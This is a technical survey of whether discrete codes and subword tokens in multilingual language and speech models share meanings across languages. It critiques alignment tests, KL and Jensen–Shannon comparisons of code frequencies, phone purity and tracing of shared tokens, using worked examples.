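The aligner misses a link when a word and its translation have different codes, which lowers recall. Precision falls when two words that don't translate each other share a code, because the aligner then proposes a wrong link. By this test, the full system splits meanings far more often than it mixes them. Nine in ten of its proposed links are right, but almost half of the sure links join words with different codes. Free translation is unlikely to explain the missing links, because recall counts only the sure ones.

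Removing loss_CA, which encourages translations of a word to share one code, lowers recall by nine points but precision hardly at all, so the loss mainly prevents one meaning from being split across several codes. Removing the contrastive loss as well lowers recall by another 31 points.

However, precision is a weak test of whether a code mixes meanings. Suppose one code covered "one", "two" and their French translations *un* and *deux*. In "He bought two books", it would still link "two" to *deux* correctly. An ordinary aligner can also do this without telling the numbers apart. Liang and colleagues joined several sentence pairs during training to separate such words, but precision was 90.1% without joining and 90.0% with four pairs joined. Either joining didn't separate the words any better, or it did and the test couldn't detect it.

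Repeated words can also lower precision, even when a code captures a word's meaning. In "He bought two books and two pens", a good code for "two" links each "two" to each *deux* in the French translation, which makes four links, only two of them right. Common words such as "the" often occur several times in a sentence, so repetition probably causes some of the 10% of links that are wrong.

It is better to judge a vocabulary by precision and recall separately than by the error rate, which combines two different faults. *WSPAlign* (2023), a paper on training word aligners, also treats the error rate as a secondary measure because earlier work found that it favours precision too much.

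Without training on parallel text, Dou and Neubig's alignment procedure, which Liang and colleagues adapted to create their training links, has an average error rate of 13.7% on the same three languages. The codes have an error rate of 35.3%, but their task is harder. An ordinary aligner only has to find the best match within a sentence pair. Two words share a code only if their hidden states are both nearest to the same one of 60,000 vectors, and even two very close hidden states can have different nearest vectors.

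### Chairs, apples and clubs

A code that mixes two senses of one word can pass the alignment test too, especially if the translation is ambiguous in the same way. To look for such codes, Liang and colleagues used CoarseWSD-20, a collection of English sentences with 20 ambiguous nouns. Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, built it from Wikipedia, where the page that a word links to identifies its sense. Liang and colleagues report counts for three of the nouns, with equally many sentences for each sense. As percentages, the counts are:

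| Word and sense | Sentences | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| chair (furniture) | 115 | 43227: 89%, 38789: 11% |
| chair (person) | 115 | 38789: 87%, 43227: 10%, two others: 3% |
| apple (fruit) | 892 | 20027: 95%, 18766: 5% |
| apple (company) | 892 | 18766: 75%, 20027: 25% |
| club (association) | 54 | 50064: 100% |
| club (nightclub) | 54 | 50064: 100% |
| club (weapon) | 54 | 50064: 100% |

The codes separate the two senses of "chair", the furniture and the person, well. Someone who saw only the code and guessed its more common sense would be right for 206 of the 230 sentences, or 90%. Human annotators who read the sentences were right for 98%. These counts also support the tracing table, where each sense has the same code as it does here.

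For "apple", the same guessing method is right 85% of the time. Only 5% of the fruit sentences have the company's code, but 25% of the company sentences have the fruit's. Loureiro and colleagues converted their sentences to lower case, so the company's name has no capital letter. The difference between "He" and "he" in the tracing table suggests that the codes respond to capitals. If Liang and colleagues used these lower-case sentences unchanged, the codes may separate the two senses better in normal text.

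On the other hand, code 20027 looks purer in this test than it would in practice, because the test has equal numbers of sentences for the company and the fruit. In the test, 21% of the code's occurrences mean the company. The full training part of CoarseWSD-20 has 1,466 sentences for the company and 892 for the fruit. With the same error rates, the company's share would rise to 30% there, and it would be higher still in business news.

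One code covers all three senses of "club", so guessing the sense from the code would be right a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Liang and colleagues attribute this to their parallel training text, where they found that most uses of "club" mean an association, only 3% mean a nightclub and almost none mean the weapon.

This explanation is convincing for the weapon. French has a separate word for it, *massue*, so translations could teach the model to use another code, but sentences about the weapon are too rare for it to learn from. The explanation is less convincing for the nightclub, because the French *club* and the German *Club* can also mean a nightclub. Even a balanced set of translations might leave the two senses with the same code.

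People find "club" difficult as well. In a sample of 50 sentences, annotators chose the right sense only 86% of the time, the lowest score for any of the 20 nouns. Loureiro and colleagues give one example that is hard even for people, about a woman whom a record producer discovered "in a club". In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six open language models, none newer than early 2025, to choose the senses of the same 20 nouns from a list. When the models gave an explanation before answering, they got 77% to 83% right for "club", compared with 94% to 98% for "chair".

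Some of this difficulty comes from deciding what counts as a separate sense. When Zhou and colleagues asked models whether "club" meant the same thing in two sentences, a model could separate a sports club from a decision-making body that the annotators treated as the same kind of club. By the model's standard, code 50064 would mix even more meanings than the table shows. But a tennis club and a wooden weapon are clearly different things, and all 54 sentences about the weapon have the same code as those about associations.

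It isn't clear at which step the system loses the distinction. Loureiro and colleagues found that the hidden states of BERT, an English model, separate the senses of "club" about as well as people do. They averaged the hidden states of labelled examples for each sense, then assigned each new sentence to the sense with the nearest average. With the larger version of BERT, this method was right 85% of the time. If the multilingual encoder's hidden states are similar, the distinction is still present just before quantization, and quantization removes it. If not, the distinction is lost earlier, and a larger codebook wouldn't help. Applying the same method to the encoder's hidden states would show which is true.

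A tracing table wouldn't reveal the problem, because all three senses have the same source word.

### Counting the languages that use a code

The alignment test covers four languages and the sense test only English. For all 15 languages, Liang and colleagues report only how many codes each language uses. They converted a sample of text in each language into codes. The samples contained 42,269 different codes, so nearly 18,000 of the 60,000 never occurred. Some were probably unused because loss_CA pushed them away from all the hidden states during training, as it is designed to do.

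Each of the 15 languages used about 27,000 codes, from 25,020 in English to 30,135 in Thai. Together they used 42,269 different codes, so each used code occurred in 9.6 languages on average (27,002 × 15 / 42,269). This average can overstate how much of the vocabulary the languages share, because it counts a language even if the code occurs in it only once. For example, a code that occurs 50,000 times in Chinese and once in each of the other languages, in a quoted Chinese sentence, counts as a code of 15 languages.

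Such strays are common in web text. In the tracing table, for example, 2% of the Chinese occurrences of code 45816 come from the English word "He". Names, numbers and web addresses also turn up in every language. Counting a language only if it supplies, say, at least 1% of a code's occurrences would help, but the published figures don't allow this.

The 9.6 looks even less impressive next to the figures for subword tokens. Each language's sample contained about 70,000 of the 250,000 subword tokens, so a token had a 28% chance of occurring in a given language and occurred in 4.2 languages on average. There are about six subword tokens for every used code. A random group of six tokens would occur in a language whenever at least one of its tokens did, so the average group would occur in 15 × (1 − 0.72⁶), or about 13 languages. Grouping tokens increases the number of languages whether or not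 their meanings match, so the 9.6 is no evidence for shared meanings.

The average also doesn't show how the languages are spread over the codes. It could be the same whether almost every code occurred in nine or ten languages, or 25,000 codes occurred in all 15 and the other 17,000 in one or two. Of the used codes, 17,249 (41%) never occurred in the English sample. Some may be too rare to have turned up there, and others may belong to words that English doesn't have.

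Liang and colleagues give 吗 as an example of the latter. It comes at the end of a Chinese sentence and turns a statement into a question. English uses "do" for this, as in "Do cats eat fish", but the aligner doesn't link the two words, and they have different codes (7221 for "do" and 28009 for 吗). The Chinese translation of "am going to" is the single token 要去. Its code differs from those of all three English words, and it could have matched only one of them because every token has exactly one code.

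Liang and colleagues count this as an advantage over translating everything into English, which would lose 吗. A vocabulary without such codes would indeed force the model to drop words like 吗 or merge them with something unsuitable. But 吗 is less specific to Chinese than the comparison with English makes it seem. Turkish *mi* and Hindi *kyā* also mark questions, and both languages are among the 15, so a truly universal vocabulary might give all three words the same code.

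The training can't easily link the question particles 吗 and *mi*, because every sentence pair includes English, which has no question particle to connect them. The contrastive loss even pushes 吗 away from "do", because the aligner doesn't link the two. Some codes may therefore be language-specific only in comparison with English.

This may affect Thai more than other languages. Thai uses the most codes, and it is the only language in which the larger model trained on codes scored lower than XLM-R Base on XNLI, the test of understanding (72.8% against 73.3%). Both results would make sense if Thai words often have codes of their own, but no alignment test covers Thai, so this is only a guess.

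### Untested pairs and untested models

Pairs without English can also be tested, because suitable text exists. *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* added test sentences to the same collection for 15 pairings of Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian, with 2,000 sentence pairs for each. Ten of these pairings involve only languages that have universal words. Agreement could be much lower than with English. For example, if an English word shares a code with its French translation half the time and with its Chinese translation half the time, and the two are independent, all three words share a code only a quarter of the time. A direct test would need word links for these sentences, made by people or by an aligner that wasn't used in the training.

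A bigger gap is that we don't know how the models that Liang and colleagues trained on the codes use them. A model could tell from the neighbouring codes whether 50064 means a weapon or an association, in which case mixing the two meanings in one code does little harm. It could also treat *est* much the same whichever of its codes it receives, so splitting the word across codes may do little harm either. Or it could rely on details missing from the glosses, such as code 45816 appearing mostly at the start of a sentence.

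The test scores don't help much in deciding whether the codes carry meaning. On Tatoeba, where a model has to pick out a sentence's translation from many candidates, the larger model trained on codes scored 79.3, compared with 63.4 for XLM-R Base. But if a sentence and its translation share about half their codes, a simple program could find many of the matches just by counting shared codes.

Changing single codes and observing the effect on the model's answers would be more informative. For example, one could take an XNLI sentence about a chair, replace code 43227 with 38789, and check whether the answer changes as it does when a person rewrites the sentence to be about a chairman. One could then make the same replacement in the French and Chinese versions. If the model uses the code to represent a seat in every language, the replacement should have the same effect in all three.

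## Codebooks compared by how often each language uses each code

A person can give many of Liang and colleagues' universal words a rough gloss by tracing them to source words, but most codebooks come without a list of source words. To find out whether languages share codes, researchers often compare how frequently each language uses each code. This comparison requires no dictionary or word alignment, but its results are easy to overinterpret.

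Liu and Niehues (2022), in *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation*, compared how often each language uses each code in a translation model. They put a codebook between the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and the decoder, which writes the translation. They hoped that when the model translated between two languages that were never paired in training, it could rely on codes learned from other pairs.

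They further trained two versions of an existing translation model with 175 million parameters. Both versions cover Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, plus a bridge language that appears on one side of every sentence pair, so this further training never pairs Javanese with Malay. In one version the bridge is Indonesian, which belongs to the same language family as the other three, and the training data has 7.1 million sentence pairs. In the other it is English, with 26.9 million pairs.

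### Sixteen codes for every token

The encoder computes a hidden state of 512 numbers for each subword token. Plain vector quantization would replace the whole hidden state with the nearest of the 10,000 codebook vectors. This often leads to codebook collapse, which Liu and Niehues call index collapse. To prevent it, they cut each hidden state into 16 slices of 32 numbers and find the nearest codebook vector for each slice, comparing only the matching 32 numbers.

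For example, suppose the hidden state is (2, 1, 0, 4) and the codebook has three vectors, (0, 0, 1, 4), (3, 1, 5, 5) and (2, 4, 0, 0). Without slicing, the first vector is nearest, at a distance of about 2.4. With two slices, the program compares (2, 1) with (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) and picks entry 2. It then compares (0, 4) with (1, 4), (5, 5) and (0, 0) and picks entry 1. The decoder receives (3, 1, 1, 4), which is about 1.4 from the hidden state.

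With 16 slices and 10,000 entries there are 10,000¹⁶ possible combinations, so the codes can represent far more than 10,000 different hidden states. But each token now has 16 codes instead of a single one that could serve as its translation, and each code describes a part of the hidden state that may not correspond to anything with a name. Entry 17 in one slice is also unrelated to entry 17 in another. One could still list source words for each slice, but the lists would be much harder to read than those for universal words.

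The codes are also "soft", meaning that at each training step the decoder randomly receives either the codebook vectors or the original hidden states. After trying several settings, Liu and Niehues gave it the original hidden states 90% of the time with the Indonesian bridge and 50% with the English one. The finished model translates using only the original hidden states. The codes therefore only summarize what the decoder reads, and two hidden states with identical codes can still differ in ways that affect the translation.

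### Comparing the frequencies

To compare languages, Liu and Niehues used a test set that contains the same sentences in every language. This is an important precaution, because with unrelated texts a difference in code use could come from the topics. For each language and slice, they counted how often each code occurred and divided by the total. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the frequencies in two languages and averaged it over the slices:

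D(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) log (P(c) / Q(c))

P(c) is the frequency of code c in one language, and Q(c) is its frequency in the other. The divergence is zero if all the frequencies match and positive otherwise.

The divergence also depends on the order of the two languages. Suppose Malay uses codes A and B half the time each, and Javanese uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence from Malay to Javanese is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. In the other direction it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The formula weights each code by its frequency in the first language, so a code that is common in the first language and rare in the second adds a lot.

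If the second language never uses one of the first language's codes, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This will happen often with a codebook of this size, because the test set has only about a thousand sentences of roughly 30 tokens each. Each code occurs about three times per slice on average, so many codes will be missing from one language by chance.

A common remedy is to replace the zeros with a tiny number, but the divergence then depends on which number is chosen. If a code has a frequency of 1% in the first language and zero in the second, replacing the zero with one in a million adds 0.09 to the divergence, while one in ten billion adds 0.18. Leaving such codes out avoids this problem but ignores the codes that the languages don't share. Liu and Niehues don't say what they did, so their values are only useful for comparing their own models.

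When English was the bridge language, it used the codes very differently from Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. Indonesian stood out much less when it was the bridge. More surprisingly, the other three languages were also closer to one another in the Indonesian version. Their test sentences and subword tokens were the same in both versions, so that difference must come from how the two encoders represent them.

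Liu and Niehues conclude that a bridge related to the other languages leads to more sharing among all of them. Translation quality, measured in spBLEU, supports this. spBLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of subword tokens it shares with a human translation. The existing model averaged 9.9 when translating between the three non-bridge languages. Training it further without a codebook raised the average to 17.7 when Indonesian was the bridge, but lowered it to 5.1 when English was the bridge, mostly because 87.4% of the output sentences were in the wrong language.

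However, the two versions with codebooks differ in more than the bridge. The Indonesian version had about a quarter as much training data, and its decoder worked from the codes only 10% of the time rather than 50%. Either difference could affect how the encoder arranges its hidden states. The effect of the bridge is probably real, since it also appears in the translation scores of models without codebooks, but the divergences may also reflect the other two differences.

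### Swapped codes

The divergence between two languages can be low even when they use the same codes for different meanings. Suppose English and Spanish each use only codes A and B, equally often. English uses A for "bread" and B for "milk", while Spanish uses A for *leche* (milk) and B for *pan* (bread). Every frequency is 50%, so the divergence is zero in both directions, even though neither code means the same thing in both languages.

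The counts ignore which sentence a code came from, so using parallel sentences doesn't help. Liu and Niehues acknowledge that this analysis treats the codes as a bag of words, so they added a test called code translation that takes the codes' arrangement into account. For each pair of languages, they replaced both sides of 100,000 sentence pairs with their codes and trained a new model to translate one language's codes into the other's. They reasoned that similar representations should be easier to translate, and scored the translations with BLEU on test sentences also converted to codes.

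This test can detect some problems that the frequencies can't. In the following cases, English again uses A for "bread" and B for "milk" equally often, except in the last row:

| Codes in Spanish | KL divergence | Code translation | Translations with the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pan* A, *leche* B | 0 | perfect | 100% |
| *pan* B, *leche* A | 0 | perfect | 0% |
| *pan* C, *leche* D | infinite | perfect | 0% |
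| A or B at random for either word | 0 | no better than guessing | 50% |
| A for everything, in English too | 0 | perfect | 100% |

The code-translation test detects the random codes in the fourth row, which have the right frequencies but no connection to the words. It doesn't detect the swap, because the new model can translate without mistakes once it learns that A becomes B and B becomes A. The model does equally well when the languages have no codes in common, as in the third row. Gaber and colleagues provide a real example with two copies of English that they gave separate token numbers, since a list of number pairs would translate one copy into the other.

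A high score shows that one sequence can be predicted from the other, which requires some regular correspondence between them but not the same codes. Similarly, a good translation program can turn Malay text into Javanese text, but this does not show that each Malay word means the same as the Javanese word with the same spelling.

Liu and Niehues found that the codes were easier to translate in the Indonesian version. The difference was largest when translating out of Malay and Javanese, which are closer to Indonesian than Tagalog is. They take this as evidence that the languages are more similar in structure as well as in the codes they use. But BLEU compares runs of at most four units, and each subword token here becomes 16 codes. If a token's codes are adjacent, 13 of every 16 runs of four codes lie within a single token, so the score depends much less on word order than it does for ordinary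 text.

A more direct test would compare the codes of words that translate each other, which would expose the swap. With 16 slices, one could count how many of the 16 codes match in each aligned word pair and compare the counts with those for random pairs. This requires word alignments, as did the test that Liang and colleagues ran on their universal words.

### How much the codes leave out

Even the direct comparison gives a perfect result in the last row of the table, where one code is used for everything. Any measure of sharing therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how much information the codes carry.

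Liu and Niehues provide one. They made the finished models translate from the codebook vectors instead of the original hidden states and compared the quality. These are the averages between the three non-bridge languages:

| Bridge | From hidden states | From codes |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 18.3 spBLEU | 14.3 spBLEU |
| English | 15.2 spBLEU | 13.9 spBLEU |

The codes clearly carry much of what the decoder needs. Liu and Niehues point out that the scores would be far worse if the codes had collapsed to trivial repetitions. But quality still falls by 22% with the Indonesian bridge and 9% with the English one, so the codes leave out information the model uses to translate.

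The version with more sharing also loses more, which makes its sharing harder to interpret. Its codes may be coarser, which could make the languages look more alike without matching their meanings any better. Or its decoder may be worse at using codes, because it received them only a tenth of the time in training. Giving both decoders codes equally often in training would help decide between these explanations.

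Liu and Niehues write that their codes allow comparisons between hidden states but are "not directly interpretable by humans", and they suggest using a codebook that corresponds to a human language. The universal words partly achieved this two years later.

### Speech codes that group languages by sound

Researchers compare the codes of speech models in the same way, but each code typically represents only 20 to 40 milliseconds of sound, so even a short word such as "bread" takes up several. Researchers often call these codes "semantic" to distinguish them from codes designed for reproducing a recording, but Guo and colleagues note that some now consider "phonetic" more accurate. A code shared by English and Spanish is therefore more like a shared letter than a shared word.

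*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition* (Conneau, Baevski and colleagues, 2020) introduced XLSR, an influential early example. The model learns from recordings without transcripts. During training, the program hides parts of the sound, and the model must pick the correct code vector for a hidden moment over 100 wrong ones. Each code vector has two slices, one from each of two codebooks with 320 codes. All languages share the same 640 codes.

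To see how languages share them, Conneau and colleagues trained one model on 12 languages and another on 17. They counted how often each language used each code and compared the frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon measure, which avoids both of the KL divergence's difficulties. It first averages the two sets of frequencies and then measures how far each is from the average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

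The result is the same in either order. It is never infinite, because any code that occurs in one language also has a positive frequency in the average. It is 0.10 for the earlier example of Malay and Javanese, and log 2, or 0.69, for two languages with no codes in common. It would still be zero for the swapped codes.

A clustering program then sorted the languages into groups. In the 12-language model, Basque, Catalan, Spanish and Italian formed one group, English, German and French another, and Arabic and Kabyle a third. Mainland Chinese and Taiwanese Mandarin were grouped together, while Cantonese was on its own. The other model grouped Bengali with Assamese, and Zulu with Swahili.

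These groups partly match language families, but Basque is close to Spanish despite having no known relatives. The two languages have the same five vowels and many similar consonants, which would explain their similar code use if the codes track sound. Some volunteers may also have recorded both languages on the same equipment, which would have a similar effect. Pashto and Kurmanji, on the other hand, are both Iranian languages but were not especially close. Conneau and colleagues say they weren't trying to recover language families.

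They also tested whether adding recordings in a similar language helps the model learn. After training on five hours of Italian recordings and then one hour with transcripts, their model got 47.6% of Italian phonemes wrong. Adding 50 hours of Spanish recordings reduced this to 24.3%, and adding 50 hours of Chinese reduced it to 30.6%. Spanish, the more similar language, helped more, but Chinese produced most of the same gain. This result is consistent with the code frequencies but doesn't show that the shared codes caused the difference, since similar languages resemble each other in many other ways.

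### English codes and Chinese codes

Languages share codes less widely in StableToken, a newer system, than in XLSR, so XLSR's groupings may not be typical of shared codebooks. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built StableToken into a speech recogniser and trained it on English and Chinese. StableToken produces 25 codes per second from a vocabulary of 8,192.

They ran it on an English and a Chinese collection of recordings, each of which gave more than 900,000 codes. These are the five most frequent codes in each language, with their share of all codes in both:

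| Code | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 0.4803% | 0.0119% |
| 3813 | 0.3693% | none |
| 3809 | 0.3377% | none |
| 3812 | 0.3090% | none |
| 3808 | 0.2957% | 0.0001% |
| 3810 | 0.0042% | 0.7531% |
| 3811 | 0.0002% | 0.7530% |
| 7910 | 0.0027% | 0.7392% |
| 3815 | 0.0001% | 0.6933% |
| 3234 | 0.0001% | 0.6815% |

Code 1877 is the most evenly used of the ten, but its language share is still 98% for English. Checking only whether each code occurs would instead suggest that the two languages share most of the codebook. The English recordings used 8,139 different codes and the Chinese recordings used 7,565, so at least 7,512 of the 8,192 codes (92%) occurred in both.

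The KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary, suggests that the two languages' usage differs beyond these ten codes, which make up less than 2% of the English total and less than 4% of the Chinese one. Song and colleagues report a divergence of 2.81 from English to Chinese and 2.05 in the other direction. Strictly, the first value should be infinite, because three of the top English codes never occur in Chinese, so it depends on how they handled the zeros, which they don't explain. It is the larger of the two, as expected, since the Chinese recordings leave 627 codes unused and the English ones only 53.

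Song and colleagues conclude that the system reserves separate parts of the codebook for sounds specific to each language. They may be right, but the recordings come from different collections, with different speakers and probably different equipment. StableToken resists noise well, but on average about 10% of its codes still changed when Song and colleagues added noise that didn't obscure the words. Comparing two English collections would show how much of the divergence comes from the recordings. Recording bilingual speakers in both languages with the same microphone would be an even better test.

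StableToken makes 13 yes-or-no decisions about each moment of sound and reads them as a binary number, rather than searching for the nearest vector. Codes with similar binary numbers therefore share most of these decisions. In the table, the second binary digit from the right is enough to separate the codes by language, since it is 0 in all five English codes and 1 in all five Chinese ones. Some pairs differ only in this digit, such as 3808 and 3810, 3809 and 3811, and 3813 and 3815.

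These pairs may stand for the same kind of sound or pause, with one digit marking the language or the recording. If so, the languages share much more than the code frequencies suggest, because comparing frequencies counts 3808 and 3810 as completely different codes. Ten codes are too few to be confident about this, especially as so many of them have neighbouring numbers. Checking which sounds the paired codes occur with would be an easy test.

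### Matching codes to sounds

The usual way to make such a check is phone purity. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun". A program first lines up each recording with its transcript, so that every short stretch of sound, called a frame, has both a code and a phone label. Each code then gets the label that it occurs with most often, and phone purity is the fraction of frames for which this label is correct:

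phone purity = Σ_k max_p n(k, p) / N

Here n(k, p) is the number of frames with code k and phone p, and N is the total number of frames. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) describes this measure as the highest accuracy possible when each code is assigned a single phone. Van den Oord and colleagues used essentially the same test when they matched their codes to phonemes.

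*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) pairs phone purity with cluster purity, the fraction of frames that have the most common code for their phone. Cluster purity falls when a codebook splits one phone across many codes, much as the reverse share does for words. The two measures should be used together because phone purity alone is biased toward larger codebooks.

In *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024), a codebook with 500 codes had a phone purity of 68.5% on English audiobooks. Training the underlying model to recognise phonemes before building the codebook raised this to 85.8%. So codes can match sounds quite closely, especially with this kind of training.

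*Exploiting Cross-Lingual Knowledge in Unsupervised Acoustic Modeling for Low-Resource Languages* (2020) warns that counting silence as a phone biases purity upward, because silence is frequent and easy to detect. For example, if 20% of frames are silent and the codes are right for 95% of those but only half of the others, including silence raises purity from 50% to 59%.

Purity has a bigger problem for shared codebooks, because researchers often compute it separately for each language. Suppose code 1 always stands for "l" and code 2 for "s" in Tamil, and the reverse is true in Telugu. Purity is 100% in both languages, even though each code stands for a different sound in each. This is the same swap as in the bread-and-milk example, but with sounds instead of meanings. Combining the frames from both languages before choosing the labels would reveal the swap, because purity would drop to 50%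 if each code appeared equally often in both languages.

Combining them requires one set of phone labels for both languages, so someone has to decide which sounds count as the same. This decision greatly affects the number of labels. In the XLSR experiments, ten languages had 474 phonemes when each kept its own list and 182 when they shared one.

Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, looked at both purity and sharing in four Indian languages. They built codebooks of five sizes from the hidden states of one speech model. These are the results for the smallest and the largest:

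| Language | Phone purity, 500 codes | Phone purity, 10,000 codes | Cluster purity, 500 codes | Cluster purity, 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 33.6% | 53.9% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Hindi | 29.1% | 52.2% | 12.6% | 4.5% |
| Tamil | 30.3% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Telugu | 31.1% | 50.2% | 15.2% | 4.9% |

Part of the rise in phone purity comes automatically from having more codes, but the larger codebook also preserved the speech better. When Kothari and colleagues turned the Bengali codes back into sound, a speech recogniser got 60% of the words wrong with 500 codes and 25% with 10,000, compared with 13% for the original recordings.

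The languages appeared to share less as the codebook grew. With 500 codes, the long "a" and the "i" each had the same most frequent codes in all four languages, but with 10,000, each language had its own. Kothari and colleagues see the sharing in the small codebook as a source of confusion rather than an achievement, because the same code could also stand for different sounds. In Telugu, for example, code 425 covered both "l" and "s".

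It is less certain that the larger codebook separates the languages. Kothari and colleagues compared only the most frequent codes for each sound, and with 10,000 codes, the most frequent one accounts for only about 5% of a sound's frames. Two languages could spread their "i" sounds over nearly the same hundred codes and still differ in which codes are most frequent. Comparing the frequencies of all the codes for "i", for instance with the Jensen–Shannon measure, would show whether the languages use nearly the same codes.

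## Subword tokens spelled alike in several languages

Most tokens in ordinary language models are readable strings, which makes them look easier to interpret than speech codes. But a reader can't tell from the string alone which language it comes from, or even whether it is a word.

### How unrelated languages come to share a token

To build a shared vocabulary, byte-pair encoding repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in the combined text of all languages. It records each step as a merge rule, such as "c" + "a" and later "ca" + "n". The tokenizer then applies these rules in the same order to text in any language, so a string that is common in English can become a token in French text even if it is rare in French.

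The French *canard* (duck) starts with the English "can", and *lapin* (rabbit) with "lap". Haslett and Cai point out that averaging the embeddings of "lap" and "in" would give little information about rabbits and much more about sitting in laps. Other shared strings have different meanings in different languages. The German words *innere* (inner) and *innen* (within) share the GPT-4 token "inn", which fits both of them, but in English an inn is a small hotel. Some fragments have no clear meaning even within one language. For example, the Malay words *riang* (carefree) and *ladang* (farm) share "ang".

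Fragments like these are normal outside English. In each of the 40 other languages that Haslett and Cai studied, most of the common words they collected consisted of several tokens, compared with only about a third in English.

The same letters can also have more than one token. GPT tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so the "bat" at the start of "baton" is a different token from the "bat" inside "verbatim".

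Where a tokenizer cuts a word depends on the text it was built from. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) compares separate tokenizers for six Slavic languages that use the Cyrillic alphabet. Of 26,939 spellings that occur in at least two of the languages, the tokenizers cut 48.7% differently. The surname Dimitrov became di-mit-rov in Russian and dim-it-rov in Serbian. The Russian and Ukrainian tokenizers differed on 31.2% of the spellings they share, and those for Belarusian and Macedonian, which are less closely related, on 61.9%. The study concludes that the cuts reflect patterns specific to each language. Such patterns may partly explain the differences, but the Belarusian and Macedonian Wikipedias are also much smaller than the Russian and Ukrainian ones, and tokenizers built from less text will disagree more. A single shared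 tokenizer would hide these differences by cutting each spelling the same way in all six languages.

### What the order of merges reveals

Each merge joins the most frequent pair at that moment, so a tokenizer's list of merges reflects the text it was trained on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) used this to estimate how much of each language that text contained. Companies often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, even when they keep the training data secret.

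The following invented example has two languages, English and Spanish, and counts from samples of equal size:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 300 | 10 |
| q + u | 20 | 200 |
| n + g | 150 | 40 |

Let a be the unknown share of English in the training text. If the tokenizer's first merge was "th", this pair must have been at least as frequent as "qu" in the mixture:

300a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 200(1 − a)

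This gives a ≥ 0.40. If the second merge was "qu", it must have been at least as frequent as "ng", which gives a ≤ 0.55. Together, the two merges put the English share between 40% and 55%, and thousands of merges narrow the range much further. In practice, some of the inequalities contradict each other because the samples aren't the text that the tokenizer was built from. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow small violations and look for the mixture with the smallest total violation.

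They tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With five languages, its typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. A simpler method, which assigns each token to the language where it is most frequent and counts the tokens for each language, had a typical error of about nine points, so these counts are a poor guide to the mix of languages in the training text. The first method is sensitive to the choice of samples, though. With ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for tokenizers built from general web text raised its error from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

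Hayase and colleagues estimate that the training text for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English. They estimate that other languages made up 3.2% of the text for GPT-4's tokenizer and 39.0% for GPT-4o's, including 2.9% French. The treatment of *canard* is less surprising given that French was a small part of the text that determined the merges, even in the newest of the three tokenizers.

These estimates describe the training text, not what tokens mean. If all French speakers swapped the meanings of *canard* (duck) and *lapin* (rabbit), and the two words were equally common, the merges would stay the same.

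The estimates describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta, for example, built Llama 3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to the list from GPT-3.5. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5% of the text used to learn the new merges was in languages other than English, whereas Meta reported that just over 5% of the model's training data was non-English.

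### Tracing a subword token

One can find out what a subword token stands for by tracing it to its source words in equally large samples of each language, much as with codes. But a subword token may be only part of a word, so for each occurrence one also has to record the complete word that contains it and whether the token covers the whole word.

Here is how this could look for the token "can" with a space before it. All the counts are invented, and so are the splits, except for that of *canard*:

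| Language | Source word | Use | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | can | whole word | 2,450 |
| English | canny | fragment | 50 |
| French | *canard* (duck) | fragment | 90 |
| French | *canapé* (sofa) | fragment | 70 |
| French | *canot* (dinghy) | fragment | 30 |
| French | "can" in quoted English | whole word | 10 |

English accounts for 2,500 of the 2,700 occurrences, a language share of 93%. In English, 98% of the occurrences are whole words. In French only 5% are, and those come from English quotations. The most common French source word has a word share of 45% and is unrelated in meaning to the French words for sofa and dinghy. So in French this token is the start of several unrelated words. Someone who didn't separate the languages would find that 91% of all occurrences are the word "can" and could easily conclude that the token means "can" everywhere.

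The reverse share, which shows how a word's occurrences spread over tokens, is less useful here than for codes, because a subword tokenizer normally splits a given string the same way each time. The word *canard*, for example, gets the same tokens unless a capital letter or a missing space changes the string.

Tracing also can't distinguish cognates from false friends when each word is a single token. Dutch and English *winter* are cognates, words with a common origin and the same meaning. Dutch *brand* means "fire", so it is a false friend of the English word. The tracing table for *winter* lists "winter" in both languages, and the one for *brand* lists "brand" in both. The two tables look equally consistent because the source word of a whole-word token is always the token's own string. Tracing doesn't have this problem with codes, where the source words for bread and milk were visibly different.

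Parallel text can help show whether a token spelled alike in two languages has the same meaning in both. In aligned sentences, the Dutch *winter* will mostly correspond to the English "winter", but the Dutch *brand* will correspond to "fire" and the English "brand" to the Dutch *merk*. The share of aligned occurrences with the same token on both sides would therefore be high for *winter* and close to zero for *brand*.

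Stray words from other languages are a surprisingly large problem when counting shared subword tokens. In Kallini and colleagues' data, 57,084 of the 68,975 different tokens in the Arabic sample also occurred in the English one, although the alphabets differ. Tokens that occurred at least once in the Chinese sample made up 99.99% of the English text. Most of these tokens must come from stray words in the Chinese text, so they are little evidence about Chinese.

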